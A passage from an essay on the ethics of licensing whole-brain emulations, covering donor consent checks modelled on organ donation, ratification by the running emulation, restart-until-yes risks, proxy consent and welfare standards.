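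A doctor responsible for the donor refers the case, and an independent assessor then interviews the donor and the recipient separately. The assessor must not be the person who explained the risks to the donor, and must have no connection with either party that would raise doubts about impartiality. The Human Tissue Authority's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015, updated 2024) tells assessors to let donors describe the operation and its risks without supplying details. If the donor doesn't understand the risks, the assessor pauses the interview for a medical practitioner to explain them again. The assessor also asks about pressure and reward, and watches for signs of trafficking, such as a companion who answers for the donor or keeps the donor's passport. The assessor usually interviews the donor and recipient together as well, to see how they behave with each other. The assessor then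 reports confidentially to the authority, which decides the case. A donor who disagrees with the decision can ask for a new one.

Assessors are not fully independent. Most work in hospitals that carry out transplants or refer patients for them, and the hospital provides the room and equipment and sometimes pays them.

There is little evidence about how much the interviews achieve. The authority approved 1,105 living donations in 2024, according to Porter, in *Key Insights on Living Organ Donation in 2024*. It refused none from 2017 to 2021, according to its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2022). The lack of refusals could mean that the check is a formality, or that doctors screen out unsuitable donors before referring them. Some donors may also change their minds during the interview, in which case the doctor withdraws the referral and the authority has nothing to refuse.

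The check has failed at least once. In *R v Obeta and others*, the sentencing judge, Johnson (2023), described how Obinna Obeta obtained a kidney at a London hospital in 2021 by claiming that his donor was his cousin. He used a fabricated affidavit and coached the donor to lie, and both the hospital's doctors and the independent assessors believed them. Obeta then helped a Nigerian senator's family to bring a young street trader from Lagos to London as a donor for their daughter. The evidence suggested that an interpreter at the hospital had agreed to coach the trader. The doctors refused this transplant because they doubted that he was mature and motivated enough, but nobody told the police or the safeguarding team. The trader escaped and went to a police station himself. After the convictions, the authority said in *UK conviction for human trafficking organ removal offence* that its checks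 were robust and that the case had never reached it. That was true of the trader, but Obeta's own donor had passed the authority's check.

In the United States, hospitals that transplant organs from living donors must provide an independent living donor advocate. The federal government imposed this requirement in 2007, after a liver donor's death in New York in 2002 led to calls for better protection. The advocate has a broader role than a British assessor. *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, by Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues, recommends that advocates follow donors through the whole process, test their understanding and help them withdraw if they want to. But advocates may work for the transplant programme if they do not routinely care for recipients. At UTMC, a university hospital in Toledo, Ohio, the donor social worker is the advocate.

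It is less clear whether an advocate can stop a donation. Hays and colleagues recommend a veto that covers only failures of consent, such as coercion or ignorance of the risks, and leaves medical and psychological suitability to other staff. They acknowledge that this is controversial and that some prefer a team decision. *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, by Steel and Humar, presents a national survey of 120 advocates which shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the individual advocate. Respondents considered a donor who understood the dangers, had the team's approval and wanted to go ahead, but whose health they thought surgery would damage. In this case, 50.7% would not approve the surgery, while 20.3% would. One answer to a question about what "independent" meant was "Independent in my title only".

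Hays and colleagues found no outcome data to show which form of the role works best, and listed its effects on donors' regret, satisfaction and trust as subjects for research. Organ donation therefore offers a tested procedure, but no proof that it improves decisions. The most useful parts to copy are the rule that one person explains the risks and another tests the donor's understanding, and the rule that the regulator decides. An emulation regulator should also pay the assessors itself. The joint interview would include the donor and a representative of the holder, because the holder, like an organ recipient, stands to gain.

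### Four difficult donors

Suppose a woman with terminal cancer applies. Illness this serious does not rule out capacity, and *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* notes that clinicians have used the MacArthur treatment interview successfully with cancer patients near the end of life. Her lack of any other way to survive is not coercion either, because patients accept desperate operations for the same reason. Her hope is a greater problem, because it gives her a strong motive to learn the right answers, and an assessor may find it hard to tell whether she believes them. Asking how likely she thinks the scan is to succeed would help. For comparison, the biostasis practitioners, who are probably optimistic, gave an average probability of 62% that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025.

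She may also run out of time. The Human Tissue Authority asks hospitals to allow three to four weeks for its decisions. But if her heart stopped before the scan, her brain would start to break down. Most of the practitioners thought its connections would probably become untraceable within hours or a few days, even with cooling. A regulator could let people complete the checks while they were still fairly well and confirm their wishes later. British assessors similarly telephone donors whose transplants have not taken place within a year of approval.

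Early dementia makes it hard to decide when to perform a destructive scan. A man with a recent diagnosis may well pass the interview, but the scan would deprive him of some good years. If he waits until he has little left to lose, he may no longer be able to consent, and the scan will record a more damaged brain. He might ask to sign now for a scan in five years. By then he might be frightened of the laboratory, or content with his life, and unable to remember why he had agreed. Organ donors can withdraw at any time before the operation, and he should have the same protection, so staff should treat resistance on the day as a refusal. Some people would then miss the emulation they had wanted, but staff would not kill anyone who was objecting.

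A depressed donor may understand everything and still be choosing the scan mainly because it is fatal. The interview could miss this because the donor's reasoning may be coherent. The emulation would probably inherit the depression, so the scan would not end the donor's suffering. A blanket ban on people with depression would be crude, though. *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* describes a drug trial that assessed capacity case by case, using either an independent professional or the MacCAT-CR. Patients without capacity could receive the initial treatment if they assented and a surrogate consented. Only those who had recovered enough to consent for themselves could enter the later, randomised phase. An emulation licence should not accept a surrogate's consent to a fatal scan, but it could likewise require treatment before the decision. A delay of a year or two would do little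 harm to a donor in good physical health.

A laboratory employee may understand the risks better than anyone, including the assessor, but her salary, friendships and reputation all depend on the project. Feygin and colleagues would exclude project staff and their immediate relatives, following the Human Genome Project, which barred its laboratories' staff from donating DNA because they might feel pressure to volunteer. The exclusion is sensible, and it is much more important for a fatal procedure than for a blood sample. She could still apply to an unconnected laboratory after leaving her job.

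### Choosing the first donors

Feygin and colleagues want the first donor to have a suitable character as well as give consent, because they expect an emulation to become superintelligent and perhaps dangerous. Candidates should be between 21 and 65, happy, friendly, charitable and averse to conflict, with characteristics that "could be considered passive". They would exclude people with dementia, a past stroke, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence.

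This selection is designed mainly to protect other people from the emulation, and it makes some sense for that purpose. If one person's mind might run as thousands of copies, a history of violence matters more than it would in an organ donor. The paper's plan also includes support for the donor after the procedure, so it allows for a donor who survives. But if the scan is destructive, the health and age limits work against the people who have most to gain. A healthy 40-year-old might lose forty years of life, far more than someone who has only weeks to live. It is reasonable to reject a brain so damaged that the emulation would suffer, but a 75-year-old with heart failure may have an excellent brain.

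The preference for passive people could do more harm. Someone who dislikes conflict is less likely to refuse work, complain to an inspector or demand to leave. A holder that wanted cheap, obedient labour would look for such a person, and could then copy them as often as the licence allowed. Feygin and colleagues also favour people who value independent thought and action, but their procedure might still select for obedience. They want the personality tests to be "a bit long and tedious" to discourage applicants who are not very interested, but such tests may also discourage people who resent pointless instructions.

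A regulator could reduce this danger by limiting the assessor to judging whether the donor is capable, informed and independent, much as Hays and colleagues would limit the advocate's veto to matters of consent. A separate panel could exclude people who seemed dangerous, and publish its criteria. That would keep a preference for docile people out of the official checks, but a holder could still pick the most docile of the donors who passed. To prevent that, the regulator would have to assign donors to holders itself, perhaps by lottery, and donors would lose the right to choose who controlled their emulations.

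## Ratification by the emulation after it starts running

However carefully an assessor checks the donor, the emulation may be a different person who has agreed to nothing. To ratify, it would have to approve, once running, of both having been created and continuing to run. It might regret having been created but still want to continue, or it might be glad it was created but want to stop.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) comes close to proposing this condition. It suggests that if an AI will be able to evaluate its own creation, its makers should design and treat it so that it will probably approve. A ratification condition would go further by requiring somebody to ask the emulation and making the licence depend on its answer. That step is extrapolated from the paper's suggestion and from medical and contract law, not taken from a published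 scheme.

### Approval, consent and contentment

Suppose a woman called Ruth signs a consent form and dies in a destructive scan, and a laboratory starts her emulation six months later. Her signature is prior consent. If her brother authorises the start on the emulation's behalf, he gives proxy consent. If a committee reasons that a mind like Ruth's would agree if it could be asked, the committee is relying on hypothetical consent, which is only a prediction.

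A running emulation might spend its days happily playing a virtual piano without knowing that Ruth is dead or that the laboratory has made three copies. Contentment alone is therefore not enough for ratification. The emulation ratifies only if it approves after somebody has told it what happened to Ruth and what its holder can do to it.

### Emergency research and childhood contracts

Doctors sometimes ask for consent afterwards too. A patient with a severe head injury cannot discuss a clinical trial and needs treatment immediately. Under EU rules, researchers may enrol such a patient first and seek consent as soon as they can, an arrangement known as deferred consent. The trial must concern the patient's condition, offer a realistic prospect of direct benefit, and add only minimal risk compared with standard treatment. Researchers may not enrol anyone they know has previously objected. A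 patient who later refuses leaves the trial and may object to the use of their data.

Researchers defer consent from patients with head injuries because treatment is urgent, but starting an emulation is not urgent, since a scan file can be kept for years. The patient was also in danger before the researchers arrived, whereas an emulation faces no danger until somebody starts it. A patient who refuses goes back to ordinary care, but an emulation has no earlier life to go back to. The rule about using data would transfer better, and a licence could let an emulation that refuses consent object to the licence holder using recordings of its mind.

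The law on childhood contracts gives people a similar second chance. In England and the United States, most contracts made before the age of 18 do not bind the minor, who can ratify them on reaching adulthood. In many American states, people can do this without saying anything. Someone who bought a car at 17 and is still driving and paying for it a year later has probably ratified the purchase.

That rule fits emulations poorly, because an emulation cannot give back its existence and carry on without it, as the driver can with the car. A holder would welcome the rule, since an emulation that simply kept running would count as having agreed. But continuing to run does not show that the emulation agreed, so ratification would have to be explicit.

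The driver also signed the original contract. The emulation signed only if it is the same person as the donor, and then it signed as a competent adult, not a child. If it is somebody new, a better comparison is the English case *Kelner v Baxter* (1866). The promoters of a hotel company bought wine on its behalf before it legally existed. The company later tried to adopt the contract, but the court held that it could not ratify something done before it existed, and the promoters remained liable. By analogy, a new person could agree to terms from now on but could not retroactively authorise its own creation, and its makers would remain answerable for creating it.

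### An argument in three premises

The case for ratification as a licence condition rests on these premises:

1. A mind that freely and competently approves of its existence has no complaint about being created.
2. Ratification shows that the mind freely and competently approves.
3. If a mind refuses, its holder can treat it in a way that does not wrong it.

If all three are true, a holder who asks the question and respects the answer wrongs no emulation.

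### Whether a glad mind can have a complaint

The first premise resembles an argument Derek Parfit made about the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that some acts seem wrong even though they give a person a flawed existence that is worth having and that they could not otherwise have had. In one of Parfit's examples, a girl has a baby at 14. Waiting would have been better, but she would then have had a different child, so it is hard to say that she made this one worse off. Parfit suggested that people in the child's position would consent to the choice that produced them and so give up any complaint.

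Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, reply that this kind of endorsement settles only whether somebody is better off existing, not whether the person responsible respected their claims. In their example, an airline turns away a passenger out of prejudice, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The passenger is alive because of the discrimination and is presumably glad to have missed the flight, but the airline still wronged them. They add that negligence law works the same way, since a careless person remains liable for an injury even if the victim also gains from it.

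People can also be glad of a decision afterwards whether or not it was correct. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines parents deciding whether to let their deaf baby have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they can expect to be glad later, because they will love the adult the child becomes, and the child will probably be glad too. But they can expect to be just as glad if they choose the implant. Both attitudes would be reasonable and well informed, but they cannot both show that the parents chose correctly.

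A laboratory could be in the same position if it could either start an emulation now, on a crude model, or wait five years for a better one. Either emulation would probably grow attached to its life and approve of it, so its approval would not show that the laboratory was right to hurry. The emulation might have a simpler complaint than Parfit's child. If the same preserved brain would have produced the same person five years later with fewer defects, the laboratory has made that person's life worse.

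The first premise is therefore too broad. An emulation that freely approves of having been created may have no complaint about being created at all, but it can still complain that it was created carelessly. A licence should not let its holder treat ratification as a waiver of legal claims.

### Whether a yes shows free and competent approval

A license holder who needs an emulation's consent has a reason to build one that will give it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult. They are especially worried about engineered consent, and about an unusually compliant individual copying itself to meet the demand for compliant workers. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* adds that nobody can obtain a mind's consent to the process that engineers its consent, because the process has to come first. In that paper's story, the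 makers of a mind called Emma respond to unwanted choices by erasing her memory, adjusting her parameters and testing her again, a process that might produce a mind that sincerely welcomes a life of filing tax returns.

The paper also discusses a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers have given it an overwhelming desire to dive into the sun and send back data. Sun Probe knows they designed it this way and is delighted. Its approval is informed and sincere, and may even be competent, but the people who benefit from that approval chose the values behind it.

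An emulation begins with a donor's values, but its makers would still have plenty of room to influence it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a long series of choices about biological detail, numerical precision and time step length. They think many combinations could be viable, and they know of no standard set of tests for choosing among them. Suppose ten versions matched the donor equally well and one of them was calmer and more agreeable. An engineer could choose that one for respectable technical reasons, without intending to secure its approval.

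A ratification condition would make this danger worse, because a holder who needed the emulation's approval would have more reason to tamper with its opinions. In this respect, an emulation could be worse off with the condition than without it.

An emulation's approval of its life, even if genuine, does not show that the life is going well. Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating minds that will probably be unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to have been created. They are particularly concerned with minds engineered to accept misery, but humans also put up with wretched lives out of duty, faith or hope, and others usually respect their decision. A regulator could likewise let an unhappy emulation continue if it wanted to, while forbidding anyone to create another like it. The licence would need to set a minimum standard of welfare as well as require ratification.

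Confusion on waking is a more ordinary problem. Linssen and Koene note that a reconstruction that misses connections between neurons could erase or distort memories, as amnesia does. If the time step is too long, model neurons can fire together when they should not. Linssen and Koene also expect a person's personality, needs and goals to shift even after a successful upload. An emulation might think it was dreaming or still in hospital and agree to whatever a kind person suggested, or it might panic and refuse.

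An assessor could adapt the donor's capacity interview and ask the emulation to explain where it is and what its holder can do. The emulation would fail if it insisted that it was lying in a hospital bed. It should not fail for insisting that it was Ruth, the donor, since well-informed people disagree about whether an emulation is the same person as its donor.

A competent emulation may still answer under duress. If it believes that refusal means deletion, agreeing shows only that it prefers existing to being deleted. Courts do not enforce contracts signed under that sort of threat. The obvious remedy is to guarantee a tolerable alternative, such as a pause or a life on different terms. But the emulation also has to believe the guarantee, and it may doubt one given by people who control everything it sees and hears.

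Finally, a faithful copy of an enthusiast will probably give its approval whatever conditions it wakes to. Most of the biostasis practitioners in the survey expected emulation to be a genuine revival, and a copy of one of them might be too pleased at having woken up to look closely at its situation. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all emulations wake to acceptable conditions, and that copies of enthusiasts approve 95% of the time in acceptable conditions and 80% of the time in bad ones. An approval then raises the probability that conditions are acceptable only from 50% to 54%, while a refusal lowers it to 20%. With numbers like these, a regulator should treat a refusal as a serious warning and an approval as very weak evidence of acceptable conditions.

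An emulation's approval still has value when the donor was an enthusiast, because consent serves as permission as well as evidence. People often give permission because of hopes they have held for years, and a bride's long-held wish to marry does not invalidate her marriage. If the emulation's hopes came from the donor, and nobody strengthened them while building it, they are a reason to think its approval is free.

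### Restarting until the answer is yes

A holder who dislikes a refusal can load the original file and ask again. The restarted emulation will not remember the earlier run. If the inputs and random numbers were the same, the software would give the same answer, so the holder would have to vary something, such as the wording of the question, the look of the room or the random noise in the model neurons.

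Suppose that each varied start has an independent 10% chance of producing a yes. The chance that *n* starts all produce refusals is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one yes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a mind has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing each time it is started, 22 starts give about a 90% chance of at least one yes, since 0.9²² is about 0.098. The first approval takes an average of ten starts (1 ÷ 0.1), nine of which end in refusal. Even a mind that would agree only one time in a hundred is not safe. The holder would need 230 starts for a 90% chance of at least one yes, and an average of 99 refusals would precede the first approval.

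With hidden restarts, a regulator also learns almost nothing from the emulation's answer. If a willing emulation says yes on 90% of starts and an unwilling one on 10%, a yes from what the regulator knows was the only start is nine times as likely from the willing emulation. But if the holder can secretly make up to 22 starts and report only a success, the willing emulation will almost certainly yield a yes and the unwilling one will yield one about 90% of the time, so the ratio falls from 9 to about 1.1.

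Real restarts would not be independent. An emulation that refused out of settled conviction might refuse every time, but a holder who studied each refusal and kept whatever had softened it could succeed in far fewer than 22 attempts. Emma's makers work in roughly this way. The calculation therefore illustrates how little protection a reluctant mind would get from refusing, but it cannot predict how many attempts a real holder would need.

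Suppose the holder starts an emulation ten times and gets a yes only on the tenth. If the ten starts are ten different people, the tenth has consented only for itself. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* makes a similar point about compensation: a generous present to a stranger does not make up for stealing from somebody else. If all ten are the same person, that person has refused nine times and the holder has erased every refusal. A hospital would not have obtained consent if it gave a patient an amnesia-inducing drug after each refusal and stopped at the first yes.

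Some donors might authorise restarts in advance because emulation is their only hope of survival and they would not want to lose it if the first version woke up in a bad mood. Staff could address this reasonable worry without a restart by waiting and asking the same emulation again, with its memory intact.

### What a refusal cannot undo

By the time an emulation refuses to ratify its creation, it has already woken up, perhaps in terror, and learned that the donor is dead. Technicians may also have read its private memories while testing whether it had them. Its holder can prevent more of these experiences but cannot undo them, even if the emulation wishes it had never been started.

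A holder might try to compensate an emulation for a bad start by giving it a pleasant two weeks afterwards. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses this using Schwitzgebel's term "hedonic offsetting", and quotes his reply that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. Compensation would be better than nothing, but the holder would still have wronged the emulation.

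An emulation that refuses ratification could be allowed to object to the use of its data, as patients can in emergency research. This would at least stop the holder from profiting, but it could also harm later emulations. If the first one had been in pain because of a faulty setting, engineers would need its records to avoid repeating the mistake. A fair compromise might let them use the records to prevent suffering but not to make the next emulation more agreeable, though the same finding could easily serve both purposes.

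Some emulations would be unable to refuse, so a rule about respecting their answer would not protect them. Anders Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights and yet have an existence "not worth experiencing", or be unable to express its wishes.

The third premise is therefore false as it stands. A holder can avoid wronging an emulation any further once it refuses, but may already have wronged it before then. How much that matters depends on how bad the period before the refusal was likely to be. Giving a mind the chance to decide for itself would justify half an hour of disorientation, like coming round from an anaesthetic, but not months of pain that nobody recognised.

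### Who decides before the emulation can answer

*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) describes a circular problem that affects any mind whose consciousness is uncertain. Ethical testing requires the subject's consent, but researchers cannot establish that the subject is able to consent until they have tested it. The paper recommends protections that increase gradually and do not depend on settling the question first. The problem is slightly less severe for emulations, because a model of a competent adult's brain is more likely than most software to be able to consent, but someone still has to decide to start the emulation before it can do so.

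One answer is to let a proxy consent. In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt compares a new digital mind to a newborn baby, whose parents can agree to experimental treatment on its behalf. She would let an ethics committee, or a guardian such as an attorney, consent for the new mind, as long as they put its interests ahead of the experiment's success. She is writing about "mindclones", which software would build from a person's digital records rather than from a brain scan, but the problem of consent is the same.

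Her account gives research ethics committees too large a role. They mainly decide whether a study may go ahead, and participants or their representatives usually give the consent. A parent who agrees to experimental treatment is choosing for a child who already exists and is ill, whereas a proxy for an emulation would have to decide whether the patient should exist at all. Unlike a new parent, however, the proxy could have instructions from the donor. Ruth might ask staff to stop the emulation if it could not recognise her brother, or if it was in pain that they could not relieve within a day. Such instructions would help the proxy predict what the emulation would want, but they should lose their authority once the emulation can speak for itself.

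Rothblatt also proposes waking the mind in stages. Engineers would first build its moral reasoning, then its emotions, and then its memories and patterns of thought, each without self-awareness. A "consciousness bridge" would connect them only at the end. The committee would first allow a small part of the connection for a short time, as drug regulators allow a very small dose before larger ones. If instruments showed a serious problem, staff would put the mind into a "sleep-mode".

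Short trials and an easy way to pause would suit an emulation well, but the separate stages would not, because a copied brain's reasoning, feelings and memories arrive together. Rothblatt also relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that pain does not really make a being suffer until it has a self. Anyone who thinks a newborn baby or a mouse can suffer should be reluctant to rely on that idea when running the emotional stage.

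Terasem, a movement Rothblatt co-founded, collects volunteers' digital records in the hope that future software can turn them into conscious versions of the volunteers. Her 2012 paper on the experiment recommends better attention to informed consent in case the software becomes conscious. The volunteers can agree to the use of their records, but the recommendation concerns a mind that does not exist yet, and it leaves open who should represent that mind.

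She has a second answer, which would make both the proxy and ratification unnecessary. In her view a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's consent is enough, just as one person may consent to "one, two or twenty-two plastic surgeries". Even if she is right about identity, it does not follow that the earlier consent is enough, because a patient who has agreed to 22 operations can still cancel the second after seeing the results of the first. If the emulation is Ruth, then Ruth can now change her mind too, and somebody should ask her whether she still consents.

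Proxies would face their hardest decisions before the emulation was finished. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems. In model selection, engineers build several versions with different settings, run them and keep the one that performs best. A version complete enough for engineers to test its memories and personality may also be complete enough to suffer. If it is a person, discarding it because its memory is poor may amount to killing someone. The chosen version can later ratify only its own existence, not the treatment of the discarded versions.

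Keeping every failed version would avoid the killing but create another burden. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's concern that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. He thinks it is unclear whether storing them while somebody made a better version would be acceptable. BioEdge quotes his warning about a growing number of emulation "patients" who use a lot of computing power and have no realistic chance of a cure. Storing a paused version should use far fewer resources than running it, so storage seems the better default when nobody knows what the version would want, although somebody could steal or restart the stored file.

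A proxy could do more good by limiting the number of failures. Before any whole-brain run, the proxy could require engineers to fit as much of the model as possible using small pieces of it. It could then approve a maximum number of trial versions, a maximum running time for each and a list of signs that would require an immediate pause. The proxy should not work for the laboratory, which will nearly always want to run another trial.

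### Asking the question properly

Staff should pause the emulation whenever it asks them to, however confused it seems, because a pause does little harm if the request was a mistake. But they should accept its approval only after it has passed a capacity interview and had time to learn about its situation. This waiting period should be measured in the emulation's subjective time. At a hundred times normal speed, a 30-day period, for example, would take about seven hours, and the interviewer would have to slow the emulation down to talk to it. At a tenth of normal speed, the same period would take 300 days.

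An independent team should finish testing the emulation's accuracy before anyone asks it for ratification. Otherwise the holder could plausibly dismiss a refusal as a malfunction, since nobody would have expected a donor who longed for emulation to refuse it. Linssen and Koene separately argue for testing straight after the upload, because the emulation's outlook will change as it gets used to its new condition. Once the team had accepted the emulation as a reasonable copy, the holder would have to accept the emulation's answer.

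The regulator should choose and pay the questioner, who should have no connection with the holder and no stake in the donor's estate. As in living organ donation, one person should explain the facts and another should test whether the emulation has understood them. The emulation would need to know how many times anyone had started it or a trial version, what the engineers had adjusted, how many copies existed and what would happen if it refused. Even a neutral questioner could not tell whether the holder had edited the emulation beforehand.

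Every start, including trial versions and runs of only a few seconds, should go into a record that the holder cannot alter. A log on the holder's own computers could not be independently verified. It would be more secure to encrypt the scan file and give the regulator part of the key, so that nobody could start the emulation without the regulator's knowledge. That would work only if no unencrypted copy had leaked, but a running emulation has to be unencrypted somewhere in the computer's memory.

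After an emulation refuses, nobody should restart it from an earlier save unless it asks for this. The ban should also cover the original scan and any version with slightly different settings, since engineers could otherwise avoid the ban by changing one setting. Some donors would lose their chance of a second life because an early version refused for reasons that a later one would not have shared, but without the ban, holders could choose which refusals count.

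Staff would also need to ask more than once. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* points out that consent at one moment does not guarantee consent later, particularly in a mind that is changing quickly. Each copy should answer for itself from the moment it separates. But frequently asking an emulation whether it wants to exist could itself become a burden on it. The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in 1992 that merely having the option of euthanasia can harm people, because they may feel they have to justify staying alive. Most later interviews could therefore deal with the emulation's work, company and treatment, and cover whether it wants to exist only if it chooses to discuss that.

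Asking repeatedly also creates the same problem as restarting the emulation until it agrees. A holder who asks a reluctant emulation every morning will probably get a yes eventually, even though the emulation remembers each refusal. To prevent this, an approval could expire after a fixed period of subjective time, while a refusal would stand until the emulation chose to reopen the question.

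## Guaranteed standards of welfare

An emulation might ratify its creation and still live badly, so a licence also needs a standard that does not depend on the emulation's approval. A regulator could define this standard, the welfare floor, in three ways:

- A limit on suffering. The emulation must not feel worse than a stated level, or must not feel that bad for longer than a stated time.
- A list of conditions. The holder must provide certain things, such as a virtual body, working senses, company, privacy and a suitable running speed, however the emulation feels.
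- A guarantee of resources. The holder must set aside enough money or hardware to keep the emulation running in those conditions if the holder goes bankrupt or loses interest.

A limit on suffering addresses an emulation's welfare most directly, but it is the hardest of the three guarantees to verify. A list of required conditions is easier to inspect, but an emulation might have everything on the list and still be wretched. Money in an outside bank account is easier still to check, but it will not help the emulation if somebody spends it badly. A licence would probably need all three guarantees.

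### The zero point

Bostrom and Shulman propose the most developed limit on suffering. They use a scale of how well a mind's life is going, where zero separates good from bad. They say designers of digital minds and their surroundings should keep the minds above zero for "an overwhelming portion of their subjective time" and never let them fall far below it. This allows some mild unhappiness but no agony. They don't give numbers for these limits. If an overwhelming portion meant 95%, for example, an emulation could spend 72 minutes of every day, or four years of an 80-year life, feeling somewhat worse than neutral.

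Some writers in the effective altruism movement want governments to enforce a stricter rule that would allow no time with welfare below zero. They argue that it would prevent a catastrophe while still allowing happy digital minds, and that hardly anyone would openly defend a right to create suffering. The rule suits emulations badly, though it might suit a mind that engineers could design from scratch. A copy of a human brain will have headaches and lose arguments. If its brother dies, it will grieve, and the licence holder could then obey the rule only by pausing the emulation or altering it so that it did not mind. Bostrom and Shulman's version is the better model for a licence because it leaves room for grief.

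Both versions require somebody to decide where zero is on a scale of welfare. Bostrom and Shulman suggest three possible scales: pleasure and pain, the satisfaction of preferences, and flourishing or quality of life. They propose the standard only to the extent that a zero point on one of these scales makes sense. The scales can also give different results. An emulation working on a hard mathematical problem might feel bad for weeks while doing what it most wanted to do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a digital mind that has strong desires but lacks many conscious experiences. Some of the specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed were confident that nothing could be good or bad for a being without experiences. Others gave reasons to think that something could, including the view that welfare probably does not consist only of pleasure and pain.

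This dispute matters less for emulations than for other software, because a conscious copy of a human brain would presumably have both feelings and desires. A regulator could limit pain and distress without deciding whether anything else contributes to welfare. To find the zero point of welfare, the regulator might ask the emulation whether it would rather have been paused for the past hour. The answers would be only a rough guide, since people are glad to have had some experiences that they would happily have skipped, such as a difficult exam.

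### What an emulation needs

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. As BioEdge quotes him, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Applied to human emulations, the principle implies that an emulation needs roughly what its donor needed, unless there is evidence otherwise.

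The publisher's announcement of the paper, Cision's *Can software suffer?*, lists the question of how to guarantee emulations a good quality of life. In a New York talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested virtual painkillers for virtual mice and warned that simulated worlds like the online game Second Life might be too boring to live in. He also asked whether a human emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can deal with people outside the simulation. The article adds that an emulated brain could not work properly without a body and surroundings, because brains build their picture of the world from the senses.

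These suggestions are too brief to serve as a licence condition. A fuller list exists for prisoners, who also depend on others for nearly everything. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2016), known as the Mandela Rules, do not bind governments, but they set minimum standards for light, temperature, food, water, exercise, health care and personal space. Prisoners should also have regular contact with family and friends, news of the outside world and a library. The rules prohibit keeping anyone in a dark or constantly lit cell.

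The rule about lighting would apply to a virtual room without much change. Other rules would depend on how engineers modelled the body. An emulation cannot die of thirst, but it might feel thirsty all the time if its brain still expected signals from a stomach and kidneys and the virtual body did not supply them.

A Gizmodo writer proposed a separate list of rights for emulations in 2010. It includes the right to conceal one's mental states and not to be shut down, experimented on or edited against one's will. Nearly all the rights restrict what other people may do, and none would require a holder to provide company or interesting surroundings, which an emulation may be unable to get for itself.

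In a related argument, *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* recommends that legal standards for octopuses, crabs and similar animals cover more than pain, and that experts work out how captivity impoverishes the experience of each type of animal. The argument is at least as strong for a human mind, which could be miserable in an empty room even without pain.

A holder could still comply with a list by providing poor substitutes, such as a chatbot for company. The licence should therefore give the emulation some choice of companions. It should also let the emulation decline anything on the list, because some emulations might prefer to live without a body.

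### Measuring an emulation's welfare

To enforce a limit on suffering, a regulator could ask the emulation how it feels, watch how it behaves, or read the activity of its simulated neurons.

The obvious first way to assess an emulation's welfare is to ask it, since an adult can usually describe a headache better than any instrument can. Linssen and Koene note that psychologists can design tests to reveal inconsistent or exaggerated answers. Those tests might expose a careless liar, but they would probably miss an emulation that steadily hid its misery for fear of deletion, or one that was sincerely cheerful because its holder had edited it. Even honest scores would be hard to interpret. Linssen and Koene point out that norms can mislead psychologists who apply them to people from a different culture. An emulation would differ from the people who supplied the norms far more than people from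 another culture do.

Behaviour is useful evidence if an emulation cannot or will not talk. Inspectors might notice that it slept badly, avoided its friends or kept seeking virtual painkillers. But such behaviour proves little by itself. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a fairly ordinary learning program could meet most of the behavioural criteria for pain in animals by nursing a virtual animal's injured leg and searching for virtual opioids. With a copied human brain, the bigger worry is missing real suffering. Many people go on working while they suffer, and a faulty link between the model brain and the virtual body could make someone in agony look calm.

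Brain readings could catch some of these cases. Before the scan, researchers would record a consenting donor's brain activity during mild pain, boredom and pleasure, then look for the same patterns in the emulation. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) consider a similar check for Emma, the emulation built from thousands of volunteers' scans. Her makers could monitor her for states that correspond to suffering in humans. But Bradley and Saad argue that she would spend much of her development in states outside the normal human range, where neuroscience might not show whether she was suffering. She might also undergo "alien harms", forms of suffering that no human can experience or imagine.

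An emulation of one donor should stay closer to the human range than Emma did, but a defective emulation, which would need monitoring most, might not. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, less detailed emulations might develop mental disorders not found in nature. In practice, researchers could also record only a fraction of the donor's neurons, and nobody can yet translate neural firing into its meaning in general.

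Linssen and Koene focus mainly on fidelity, or how closely an emulation matches its donor. Their suggested tests of the neural network measure how often neurons fire, the gaps between firings and how synchronously they fire. Their tests of the person include mazes, memory tasks, vocabulary, planning puzzles and questions about private memories. It is unclear what score should count as a pass, and they regard even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

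Fidelity tests could reveal faults that cause suffering, but they do not measure welfare. Linssen and Koene would expect a faithful emulation of someone with dyslexia to have dyslexia. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of a depressed person would be depressed, and could pass every fidelity test while falling below the welfare floor. An emulation edited to be cheerful might meet the welfare floor but fail the fidelity tests.

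This difference makes the two kinds of test useful together. If an emulation's reported happiness rose sharply while its personality moved away from the donor's, an inspector should ask whether anybody had edited it. Uploading itself may change a person's outlook, so the evidence would be only suggestive, and tests taken soon after the emulation is first run would be a better baseline than tests of the donor.

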